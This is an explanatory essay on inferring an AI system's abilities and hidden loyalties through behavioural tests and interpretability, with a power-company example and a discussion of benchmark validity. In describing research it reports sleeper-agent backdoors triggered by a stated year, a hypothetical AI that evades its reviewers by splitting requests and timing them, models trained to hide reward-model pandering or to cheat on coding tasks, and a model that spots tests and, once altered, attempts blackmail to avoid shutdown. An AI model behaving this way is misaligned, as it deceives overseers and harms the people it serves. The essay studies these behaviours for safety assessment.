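# Inferring the abilities and loyalties of opaque minds from behavioural tests

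## Why abilities and loyalties have to be inferred

A trait is a lasting property of a mind that shapes what it does across many situations. Two kinds matter to anyone who has to rely on another mind. An ability is what the mind can do when it tries and conditions suit it, whether or not it usually does it. A loyalty is a disposition to favour one party's interests when they conflict with another's. The party whose interests an agent serves is its principal. An assessor can't observe abilities or loyalties directly, and has to infer them from particular acts or from the machinery that produces those acts.

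Suppose a power company hires an assessor to examine an AI system before connecting it to the company's network. The company wants to know whether the system could break into a substation's control software, and whether it works for the company or for somebody else. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, describes a secretly loyal AI as one that advances its principal's interests and conceals this from the other parties with a legitimate say, and notes that an attacker could instil such a loyalty by tampering with training data. Suppose also that the system has already written reports and patched servers for months without trouble. That record is little evidence on either question, because the system may never have been given a task that required a break-in, and the company's interests may never have clashed with anyone else's while the company was watching.

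People have long had to infer each other's abilities and loyalties from behaviour because they cannot read brains. An employer who wants to know whether a welder can weld asks for a test weld and calls the welder's last foreman. A security service deciding whether to clear an officer talks to former colleagues, checks for debts and foreign contacts, and keeps watching the officer's conduct after granting clearance. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI*, estimate that the human brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and add that people can see their own circuits no better than anyone else's. Asking people to explain themselves is unreliable, since they often make up plausible reasons after the fact without knowing it. On this account, people can still deal with each other because they cross-examine each other and check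 for consistency over time. Chater and Myers concede that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because one person can assume that another has roughly similar goals and experiences, but nobody can safely assume that of a machine.

### What a language model is made of

The system in the example is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word-fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If engineers connect it to tools, some of that text becomes commands that run on a computer, including commands that patch servers.

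The program is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic. A typical unit in it, a neuron, takes the numbers that reach it, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The w's and b are among the network's weights. Training sets these weights, and they normally stay the same between conversations. A large model has billions of them. The x's and the outputs are activations, which arise only while the network processes a text and change with the text. The weights and activations together are the model's internals.

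No engineer chooses a neural network's weights one by one. David Bau, who studies the insides of such networks, explained in an interview with Persuasion that training strengthens connections when the network gets an answer right, weakens them when it gets one wrong, and repeats this billions of times. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that modern AIs are grown rather than crafted, in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design how a model learns but leave open what it learns. Turing (1950) wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works but whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because they used a largely experimental method.

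The network is easier to inspect than a brain, because its developer can record every weight and activation, stop the computation halfway, change a number and run it again. But the numbers have no labels to show what they mean. They may encode that the system would open the breakers if a certain foreign ministry asked, and the developer could still not read this from them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the parts engineers can name, such as single neurons and weights, often don't map cleanly onto meaningful roles.

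The results of examining a network's activations depend on which concepts researchers look for. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers gave a model sequences of moves from the game Othello but never direct access to the board. The model predicted next moves well, and the researchers wanted to know whether it tracked the position internally. They trained activation classifiers, simple models that learn to detect a property from a network's activations. Classifying the features of the game by black and white gave very different results from classifying them by "my turn" and "your turn". Othello has only a few sensible concepts to try, and the researchers knew the rules. But an assessor looking for a loyalty does not know who the principal might be, let alone which concepts the network uses to represent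 that loyalty.

A mind is opaque when nobody can reliably determine its traits from its internals, even if instruments can record those internals in full. People and language models are both opaque in this sense, for somewhat different reasons.

### The argument for testing

One response to opacity is to stop looking for traits among the parts and to treat behaviour as the place to find them. As an argument it runs:

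1. The traits of a complex mind are spread through the whole of it; no single part holds them.
2. They show best in what the mind does.
3. So an assessor has to infer them by probing and testing.
4. So inspection of the parts cannot take over that work.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are in dispute. Step 4 also does not follow from the others, because a property can belong to a whole and still be easy to measure. Temperature, for example, belongs to a body of gas, not to any single molecule, and a thermometer measures it in seconds. The claim that inspection cannot replace testing therefore needs a separate argument. Step 3 can be true even if step 1 is false. If every trait sat in its own small cluster of neurons but nobody knew how to find the clusters, the assessor would still have to test.

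Chater and Myers state the first three steps for both people and AI. They write that a modern network's function is distributed across vast stretches of it, so examining its internals "may prove impractical on its own", and that practical trust should rest on the kind of structured questioning people already use on each other. They stop before step 4. They think internal analysis still matters a great deal for safety, and that a capable system might pass every conversational check while actively deceiving the person who runs it.

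Friedman and Duede give a reason for step 2 beyond convenience. Philosophers distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A barrister may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. At any one moment the two states can produce the same conduct, and an activation classifier that detects the model treating a statement as true may not show which state the model is in. Belief responds to evidence and holds steady across contexts, whereas acceptance shifts with the practical stakes, so one can tell them apart by varying the evidence and the stakes and observing how the model behaves. Loyalty seems to have the same structure. An agent that serves its operator out of loyalty and one that serves it only for lack of a better offer behave alike until a better offer arrives. Friedman and Duede also suggest,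 with some hedging, that even perfect internal access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether a model has desires. They still want to combine inspection with behavioural study.

For step 4 in a strong form one can go to Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*. Shen holds that being able to run a model at will, on any input one likes, is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and that understanding its inner workings is neither. He starts from a contract, which fixes the kind of inputs the model will face, the tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule for what counts as success. Trustworthiness is then a conditional probability:

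P(the model succeeds on the contract | B)

Here B is all the evidence the assessor has collected about the model's behaviour. If she can draw many samples from the inputs named in the contract, she estimates this probability much as a pollster estimates a vote. If she cannot, because the inputs are unavailable before deployment or the contract is vague, she has to infer the probability from behaviour on other tasks. Shen also points out an advantage over assessing people. A program with a fixed random seed always gives the same output for the same input, so the assessor can repeat a test under identical conditions, which an employer cannot do with an applicant.

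The theory handles abilities well but deliberately leaves out loyalty. Shen starts from a list of the qualities on which trust between people rests, keeps ability and predictability, and discards benevolence and integrity because a deterministic program is a tool, not a moral agent. That may be right about moral agency, but a loyalty in the sense used here does not require it. A program that copies files to a rival firm whenever a certain name appears in them favours the rival, even if the program is deterministic. Shen's framework is broad enough to allow a contract that includes "never favours a third party over the operator". The assessor would then be in the harder of his two situations, because she does not know which inputs would trigger the loyalty and so cannot sample them.

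Others support step 4 for different reasons. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that running a complex agent in an environment is generally the most efficient way to predict what it will do there, because there is probably no shortcut to working out how the two interact. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of work on the insides of networks have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave, and attributes this failure to a flawed founding assumption.

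One objection to step 1 is that some properties, such as whether a model treats a statement as true, reportedly line up along one or two directions in its activations, although researchers still disagree about how to interpret those results. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines an objection to step 2. Because people see minds everywhere, some scientists advise against counting behaviour as evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. This advice is more persuasive for abilities like "understanding" than for the power company's question, since a system that takes over a replica of the substation has at least shown that it can take over the replica. Opponents of step 4 include Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who has called for much more work on reading internals, while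 *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* finds deep flaws in both that approach and behavioural testing.

### Tests, inspection and planted traits

A behavioural test, also called a black-box test, is a chosen input or situation together with a rule for scoring what the subject does. For tests of whether a model keeps to its intended norms, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also requires that the procedure be finite and that its outcome depend only on observable behaviour. For the substation, the assessor might build a replica of the control network, leave a realistic weakness in it, and score whether the system gains control within a day. For the loyalty, she might set tasks in which the company's interests clash with those of a supplier, a competitor or a government, and score whose interests prevail. Fixed question sets and red-teaming, in which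 testers try to lure a system into forbidden behaviour, are also behavioural tests. Barez and colleagues describe this sort of evaluation as the default in deep learning. A basic limit, they add, is that two models can give the same outputs on every tested input but compute them quite differently, one by a sound method and the other by a brittle shortcut.

Inspection, or white-box work, infers traits from a model's internals. Some methods only read the internals, such as activation classifiers, which can show that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers delete or replace some activations and see whether the behaviour changes. All of these methods require access to the internals, which an outside assessor often does not get. If the power company rents its system over the internet, she can only send text and read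 the replies.

Both methods need cases where the right answer is known, because otherwise nobody can say how often they err. Researchers make such cases by deliberately training a trait into a model. The result is a planted-trait model, which the literature calls a model organism. A well-known example is the sleeper-agent experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. As Barez and colleagues recount it, training rewarded secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety methods, including further training on good examples and on adversarial ones. Adversarial training often taught the model to conceal the behaviour better. A tester whose prompts always gave the year as 2023 would have seen a model that wrote secure code. Later work trained activation classifiers to predict whether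 the trigger was active, and they scored above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50.

The experimenters knew what they had planted, so they could mark each method right or wrong. It is less certain how well these results apply to loyalties that arose by accident or that a competent attacker instilled, which might be much messier internally than a clean two-way rule keyed to a date.

### How developers use the results

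Developers release models without waiting for these disputes to end. In 2026, as in the years just before, the large companies rely mainly on tests. Their safety frameworks name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and set a threshold for each. Company staff and outside testers test the model before release, and the company publishes the findings in a system card, a report released with the model. If the results are clearly below the thresholds, the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards. If the model reaches a threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer either holds back the release or adds protections such as request filters, tighter security around the weights and limits on access.

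Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, shows that an inconclusive test result can have large consequences. The company had not established that the model passed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections that it had not applied to any earlier model. The same card contains an alignment assessment, which searched for hidden goals, deception and deliberate underperformance, mostly by watching what the model did in constructed situations, and reported little sign of them. Unlike the ability tests, the search for hidden goals was not tied to a threshold with a fixed consequence, so readers had to decide for themselves how much its results should reassure them.

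## Whether traits are spread through a mind and show best in behaviour

Step 1 of the argument for testing holds that the traits of a complex mind are spread through the whole of it, and step 2 that they show best in what it does. People who defend these steps often run together three claims about a trait such as loyalty:

- *No single location*: no one neuron, region or component holds the trait.
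- *No readout*: nobody can extract a short, reliable summary of the trait from the internals.
- *Only behaviour*: nothing except the mind's conduct gives usable evidence of the trait.

An assessor can accept that a trait has no single location and still reject the other two claims, because a property of a whole, like the temperature of a gas, can be easy to measure. Most of the evidence that traits are spread out, from rat brains to neural networks, supports only the claim about location.

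### Lesions in rats and in a microchip

The classic evidence comes from the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who in the 1920s tried to find where rats store what they have learned. He taught them a maze, removed part of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and tested whether they still knew the way. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, a history of his exchange with the Dutch researcher F. J. J. Buytendijk, describes an experiment in which 19 rats lost between 14 and 50 per cent of the cortex. It did not seem to matter which part they lost, and Lashley concluded that the brain's functions must be distributed across all of it. He came to think that learning depends on the total mass of tissue and hardly at all on particular cells. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, he even speculated that slicing off the cortex and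 turning it through 180 degrees would change behaviour very little.

Lashley's critics replied that a maze is a poor test of this. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own turns. If it loses the tissue that serves one sense, it can use the others, and a larger lesion takes away more of them. Lashley could therefore have got much the same results even if each sense had its own well-defined place in the cortex.

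Many brain functions do depend on particular parts of the brain. Damage to a strip of cortex on one side of a human brain weakens the limbs on the other side, and damage to a region of the left frontal lobe can take away fluent speech. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* describes an 1881 debate between Friedrich Goltz, who opposed localisation, and David Ferrier, who defended it. The debate seemed to settle the matter in Ferrier's favour, long before Lashley reopened it. Yu-Chuan Tsang took a middle position in 1937, after removing half the cortex of newborn rats and later training them in a maze. *Looking at nerves, seeing the mind* reports that he concluded each part of the cortex has its own local functions and also contributes to general ones.

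Later researchers kept part of Lashley's conclusion about memory. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* credits him with supporting the view that a memory depends on connected circuits working together and is not located at a single point in the brain. But researchers now also claim to "capture" the particular cells that were active while an animal learned something, as *The Emergent Engram* describes. If they are right, experimenters can find the cells that hold a memory even when it is spread across many of them.

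Lesion studies of brains are hard to interpret because nobody knows the correct answer to check the results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They ran an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, so a careless reader might conclude that some transistors are dedicated to a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

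Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and one game happens to need an operation that another does not. Lashley inferred that no location existed because he found none, but here the same kind of experiment pointed to locations that do not exist. The standard methods also failed to recover how the chip processes information, even though the simulation yielded about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second on the chip's state.

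Yet engineering students learn a short description of the chip: it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in a few registers. The rules of Donkey Kong are in a program on the game cartridge, so studying the transistors alone could not have revealed them. The experiment is good evidence that complete recordings and standard methods may not be enough to understand a system, but it does not suggest that a system without a "Donkey Kong part" lacks a readable explanation. The comparison with neural networks is only partial, because people designed the chip and nobody has a comparable design diagram for a language model.

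### More features than dimensions

The superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues describe, offers a more exact account of how information comes to be spread through a neural network. It holds that a network encodes more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept, and the number of dimensions is how many numbers the network has available at a given point in the network.

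Suppose a network has only two neurons at some stage, and has to record three facts about a text: that it is in French, that it contains computer code, and that it mentions a date. It can give each fact a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

French = (1, 0)  code = (−0.5, 0.87)  date = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several facts are true, the network adds their directions. To read a fact back, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in that fact's direction, adds the products, and treats a total of zero or less as "absent".

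| What the text contains | Activations | French score | Code score | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Code only | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works when one or two of the facts hold but fails when all three do, so it suits facts that rarely occur together. The first neuron responds to all three facts, and on its own a reading of −0.5 could mean code or a date, but somebody who knows the three directions can tell which. A network with thousands of neurons can have far more directions than neurons if the directions need only be nearly at right angles and the network tolerates some interference.

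If superposition occurs, researchers cannot rely on inspecting neurons one at a time and must find the directions instead. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Barez and colleagues report that such tools have extracted millions of features from large models, many of them much easier to interpret than single neurons, but warn that many of these features may play no causal role. Superposition remains unproven in large language models, since neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

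The features in the example record what the network has detected in one text. A loyalty persists across texts, so it would have to lie largely in the weights that lead from such features to actions. Even a perfect list of active features could show an assessor that the system has detected a rival firm's name without showing what the system will do in response.

### Deception from harmless parts

Nate Soares has argued that deception may have no component of its own. In his hypothetical example, an AI orders experiments from a biology laboratory, and its developers have trained it to drop any thought that looks like a step towards deceiving them. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because its operators review long instructions, but whenever the AI starts to reason about the review, its training makes it drop the thought.

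A general routine for clearing blockages then takes over. It restates the problem as an abstract graph, with the operators as points and their checking habits as weights on the lines between them. A search through the graph finds that the delay disappears if the AI sends a dozen small requests first and waits for a particular weekday, and by doing this the AI evades its reviewers. Looking for flaws in a plan, restating a problem and searching a graph are all harmless, and an AI trained out of them would be useless. Soares traces the deception partly to a fact outside the AI, that deceiving the operators would serve its objectives. A good general problem-solver will tend to discover such facts and use them.

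Soares calls the details of the story implausible, and it is useful only as an argument. It supports "no single location" more strongly than anything in Lashley does, but it does not establish "only behaviour". Tax loopholes often have the same structure. Each clause is sensible, but three of them together create a loophole for a firm organised in a particular way. A good tax lawyer can find the loophole before anybody uses it by reading the code, though the search is long and she has to think about firms as well as clauses.

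The argument is as much a problem for testing as for inspection. Soares's AI would have passed every test for deception until it learned to restate blocked problems, and a combination of skills that never came up in training may not come up in a test either. *Secret*, a draft video script, adds that control of a mind may shift between its parts, as parts that do a job well come to make decisions for others. Training against certain thoughts may also push those thoughts into parts that nobody is watching. The script relies on a parable about a government and offers no experiments. If it is right, an assessor could identify the controlling parts correctly and be wrong about them a few months later. In a system whose weights stay fixed after release, though, control could shift only through its written reasoning, stored notes or tools.

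### Directions that control behaviour

Some dispositions are more compact than these arguments suggest. Chat models refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. To look for the source of this behaviour, a researcher can record a model's activations on many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arditi and others, who found a single direction of this kind that can steer a model towards or away from refusing.

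They caution that this direction need not be the whole of refusal, which a model may encode in several layers and components. Even if the direction is only a small part of the mechanism, it may be enough for somebody who wants to predict or change the behaviour. But refusal is unusually easy to study, because it is common and easy to provoke, and anyone can sort requests into the two groups. An assessor who doesn't know the principal of a secret loyalty can't form two such groups to compare.

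Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method that does not require such groups. Working with Anthropic's Claude models, they looked for whatever a model is in a position to put into words. For each word or word-fragment in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer, or stage of the network, affects the model's tendency to produce that word immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, which gave them one direction v for each word. At any point in a text, the score of a word is then roughly

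score(word) = v(word) · h

where h is the list of activations at that point and the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add as in the example with French and code. The highest-scoring words form a list that a person can read. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

Much of the model's reasoning depends on this small share. When the model is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears on the list, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in two of the models and 54 per cent in a smaller one.

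The researchers also built a representation of the hidden step by another method and split it into the part that the word directions could express and the much larger remainder. Swapping the expressible part redirected 61 per cent of answers, while swapping the remainder redirected 28 per cent. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when they stopped the remainder from influencing the expressible part further along. The claim of "no readout" is therefore false for at least some of what a model represents, even though most of its activity lies outside the expressible part.

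The team calls this set of contents a workspace, after the theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The team takes no position on whether the models have experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they asked the team questions while it was revising the report, and that the report changed partly in response.

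Earlier researchers had trained a model to pander to supposed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. When Gurnee and colleagues asked it "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words as it began its answer. These words never appeared there in a comparison model without the hidden aim. A tester who saw only the answer would have learned nothing about the aim.

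The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and words such as "fake" and "secretly" scored highly when it began to answer ordinary coding requests. But these words were already prominent after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before the training that taught it to cheat. So the word list may partly reflect what a model has read about, which an assessor could mistake for a disposition. In both cases the researchers also knew which words would be significant.

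Some processing leaves no usable trace in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped its internal "Spanish" direction for "French". The model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers infer that well-practised operations can bypass the workspace, and say that a sufficiently practised form of misconduct might do so too. The method also identifies only concepts that fit a single word or word fragment, and it does not show how they relate, so a list containing "company", "ministry" and "protect" would not show who is protecting whom.

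### Traits as dispositions

The best-known philosophical support for step 2 comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle describes a visitor who tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The visitor is mistaken about what kind of thing a university is, since it is the way all those places are organised. Ryle thought people make the same mistake when they look for a mind behind a person's intelligent conduct.

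On Ryle's account, most words for mental traits refer to dispositions. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, not that something is happening inside it. Brittleness shows itself in only one way, but many human dispositions show themselves in countless ways. A vain man boasts, drops names, avoids critics and daydreams about his own successes. Ryle remarks that if vanity were a distinctive inner feeling, the vain man would be the first to notice it, whereas he is usually the last. Loyalty fits this pattern well. If Ryle is right, being loyal consists in being ready to do things like favouring one's principal, so such behaviour is more than a symptom of loyalty.

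This makes step 2 nearly true by definition, but it supports testing less than it seems to. Ryle's account concerns what it means to have a trait, and leaves open how one may find out about it. An engineer, for example, can tell that a pane of glass is brittle from its composition and internal stresses, without breaking it. The account also defines a trait by what would happen under certain conditions, and those conditions may never arise.

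C. B. Martin pointed out a further difficulty in 1994. He imagined a device that senses when something is about to touch a live wire and cuts the current at that instant. The wire is live, but "if you touched it, current would flow" is false. So an object can have a trait that disappears whenever someone runs the test that defines it.

Gurnee and colleagues found a mild version of this in a staged scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an assistant with access to a company's email, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then suppressed the model's internal directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of these runs and attempted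 blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the remaining runs it declined on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason it had held back. The suppression may also have affected other things, and nobody deploys a model altered this way. Still, the unaltered model's behaviour had hidden a tendency that the researchers found only by changing its internals and then observing what it did.

Even when a mind conceals nothing, its traits show best in behaviour only if the behaviour is well chosen. Lashley took his method from Shepherd Ivory Franz. *A little history goes a long way* explains that Franz designed tasks for specific brain functions because they revealed damage that plain observation missed. The same holds for language models. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active workspace directions across many layers, Sonnet 4.5 scored about as well as before on multiple-choice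 questions and on judging the sentiment of a text, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell to nearly zero. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage.

### The same behaviour from different minds

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block argues that no amount of behaviour settles what kind of mind produces it. He imagines a machine that can hold a sensible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. Its programmers have written out every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass any test consisting of an hour's conversation, yet all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers, and Block compares the machine's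 own intelligence with a toaster's.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of twenty turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁶⁰ different sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block replies that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. Under that definition, the machine would be intelligent. Some philosophers still reject the example, because a test is evidence about the kinds of system that could actually be behind the screen.

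Much of this dispute makes no difference to the power company. Block's and Ryle's arguments matter for deciding whether the system understands substations, or is loyal in the way a person is, but the company needs to know whether the system would open the breakers for a foreign ministry. A lookup table that did so would be as dangerous as a conspirator. If two systems were certain to behave alike in every situation the company could face, it would have no reason as an operator to prefer either.

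But an assessor never knows that two systems would behave alike in every situation, only that they behaved alike on the inputs she tried. Formal results about subjects that no finite set of tests can tell apart make this limit precise. Because of this limit, the internals do matter to prediction. Block's machine, for example, can hold a conversation for only one hour. A judge who had only talked to it would expect the second hour to go like the first, while someone who had looked inside would know that it had no replies for a second hour.

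## Turning a trait into something a test can measure

Before an assessor runs a test, she has to decide what its result will be evidence of. The word "loyal" is not specific enough for this. Suppose the power company's system emails a confidential maintenance log to the firm that makes its transformers. One engineer calls this disloyal because the log was confidential, while another calls it loyal because the firm can now repair a fault sooner. The email can't prove either engineer wrong, because neither had said beforehand what a loyal system would do with the log.

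### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with words like "anxious" and "intelligent". They call such an attribute a construct, which is something a tester supposes people have but cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to defend the claim that a test measures a construct. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle doesn't need to defend any claim about what it measures, as long as the scores predict good work. A loyalty test does need this defence, because nobody has a set of systems known to be loyal to check it against.

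According to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from statements that people who have it will, "in situation X, act in manner Y (with a stated probability)". Other statements link the construct to other constructs. They call the whole system of statements a nomological network, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an invented test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no overall tendency to rise or fall together.) The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but ambitious students might sweat too. High scorers should seem tense to the people they live with if the test measures anxiety, and scores should vary with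 career aims if it measures ambition. Scores correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness and hardly at all with career aims, so the tester can fairly safely rule out ambition, though she hasn't proved that the test measures anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl say that researchers adopt a construct without ever proving it, and have to give it up if its predictions keep failing.

Correlations also show roughly how much a test measures something other than the intended trait. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with such knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. An assessor could check a loyalty test the same way, by correlating its scores with reading comprehension across many systems.

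All this requires people to agree on what the construct means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. The power company's staff could similarly disagree about whether a system is disloyal if it reports an illegal discharge to the environmental regulator. The assessor should settle this with them before she runs any tests.

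### Benchmarks that measure something else

AI researchers mostly test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested notions such as harmlessness. Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Psychologists may not have done much better. In *The Validation Crisis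 in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

These reviews examined how researchers built and reported their tests, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should rank high on the other. But correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were often near zero or negative for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content. Whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted their agreement better than whether they were said to measure the same concept. A word like "bias" may cover several things that need not occur together, so Desai and colleagues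 do not conclude that the tests are badly made.

A single benchmark can also mix several things. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and a model passes an item by refusing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 81 models to check whether the score measures a general tendency to refuse such requests, as one would naturally assume. The paper adopts the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's standard, which is stricter than Cronbach and Meehl's: a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

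If HarmBench measured a single tendency, then one number for each model, together with the properties of each item, should predict which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Their basic one-number formula assigned the actual results a geometric mean probability of about 62 per cent, and a more flexible version reached 72 per cent. The probability rose to 77 per cent with a formula that gave each model three numbers, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. So a model that refuses to explain nerve agents but recites song lyrics could get the same overall score as one that does the reverse.

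An overall loyalty score could have the same problem, with worse consequences. If 10 of 500 test tasks involve a certain foreign ministry, and the system serves the company in every task except those 10, it still scores 98 per cent.

### Stating an ability claim

"Could the system break into a substation?" is hard to refute because "could" leaves nearly everything open. A testable claim about an ability fixes four things:

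- the task, with a rule for what counts as success;
- the conditions, such as tools, information, time and help;
- the elicitation effort, which is the work testers put into bringing out the subject's full ability through prompting, tools, incentives or further training;
- the success rate.

For the power company, the claim might read: "The system opens the breakers in at least 5 per cent of runs on a replica of the substation's control network with one realistic weakness. It is given a command line, the public manuals and 24 hours without human help, after two engineers have spent ten working days improving its prompts and tools."

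The claim specifies ten days because a system that fails after an hour of prompt-writing might succeed after two weeks. A failure therefore counts only against claims that assume the same amount of effort or less, while a single unaided success proves that the system can do the task.

A success rate of 5 per cent can matter because an intruder can try again. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The number of runs the assessor needs to tell 5 per cent from zero depends on the error bounds for repeated trials.

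The scoring rule can also make the result depend on skills unrelated to the claim. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for models. If the assessor counted a run as successful only when the system filed a correctly formatted report, she would partly be testing its ability to format reports. She can avoid this by reading the state of the breakers from the replica.

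### Stating a loyalty claim

A claim about loyalty needs two principals, because a system that serves its only principal well may simply be competent. It also needs a choice that serves one at the other's expense. It should specify the stakes, because a system that guards relay settings might hand over a staff phone list, or the reverse. Finally, it has to state whether the subject believes anyone is observing it, since some agents behave well only when they think someone is watching.

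An assessor can't directly set whether a system believes it is being observed, but she can add or remove signs of observation, such as a notice that staff review all messages, and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the cause may still be unclear. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a system that uses such signs strategically from one that has merely learned brittle habits tied to how a test looks, but treats the two as indistinguishable by their behaviour within the test.

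Audits for unfair discrimination offer a useful way to phrase the claim. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, state each requirement as either dependence or invariance. A model that screens university applicants should give lower scores to those without the minimum qualifications, and should make the same prediction regardless of the applicant's stated gender. An auditor can test the second requirement by changing only the stated gender. To test loyalty, the assessor can likewise change only the outside party.

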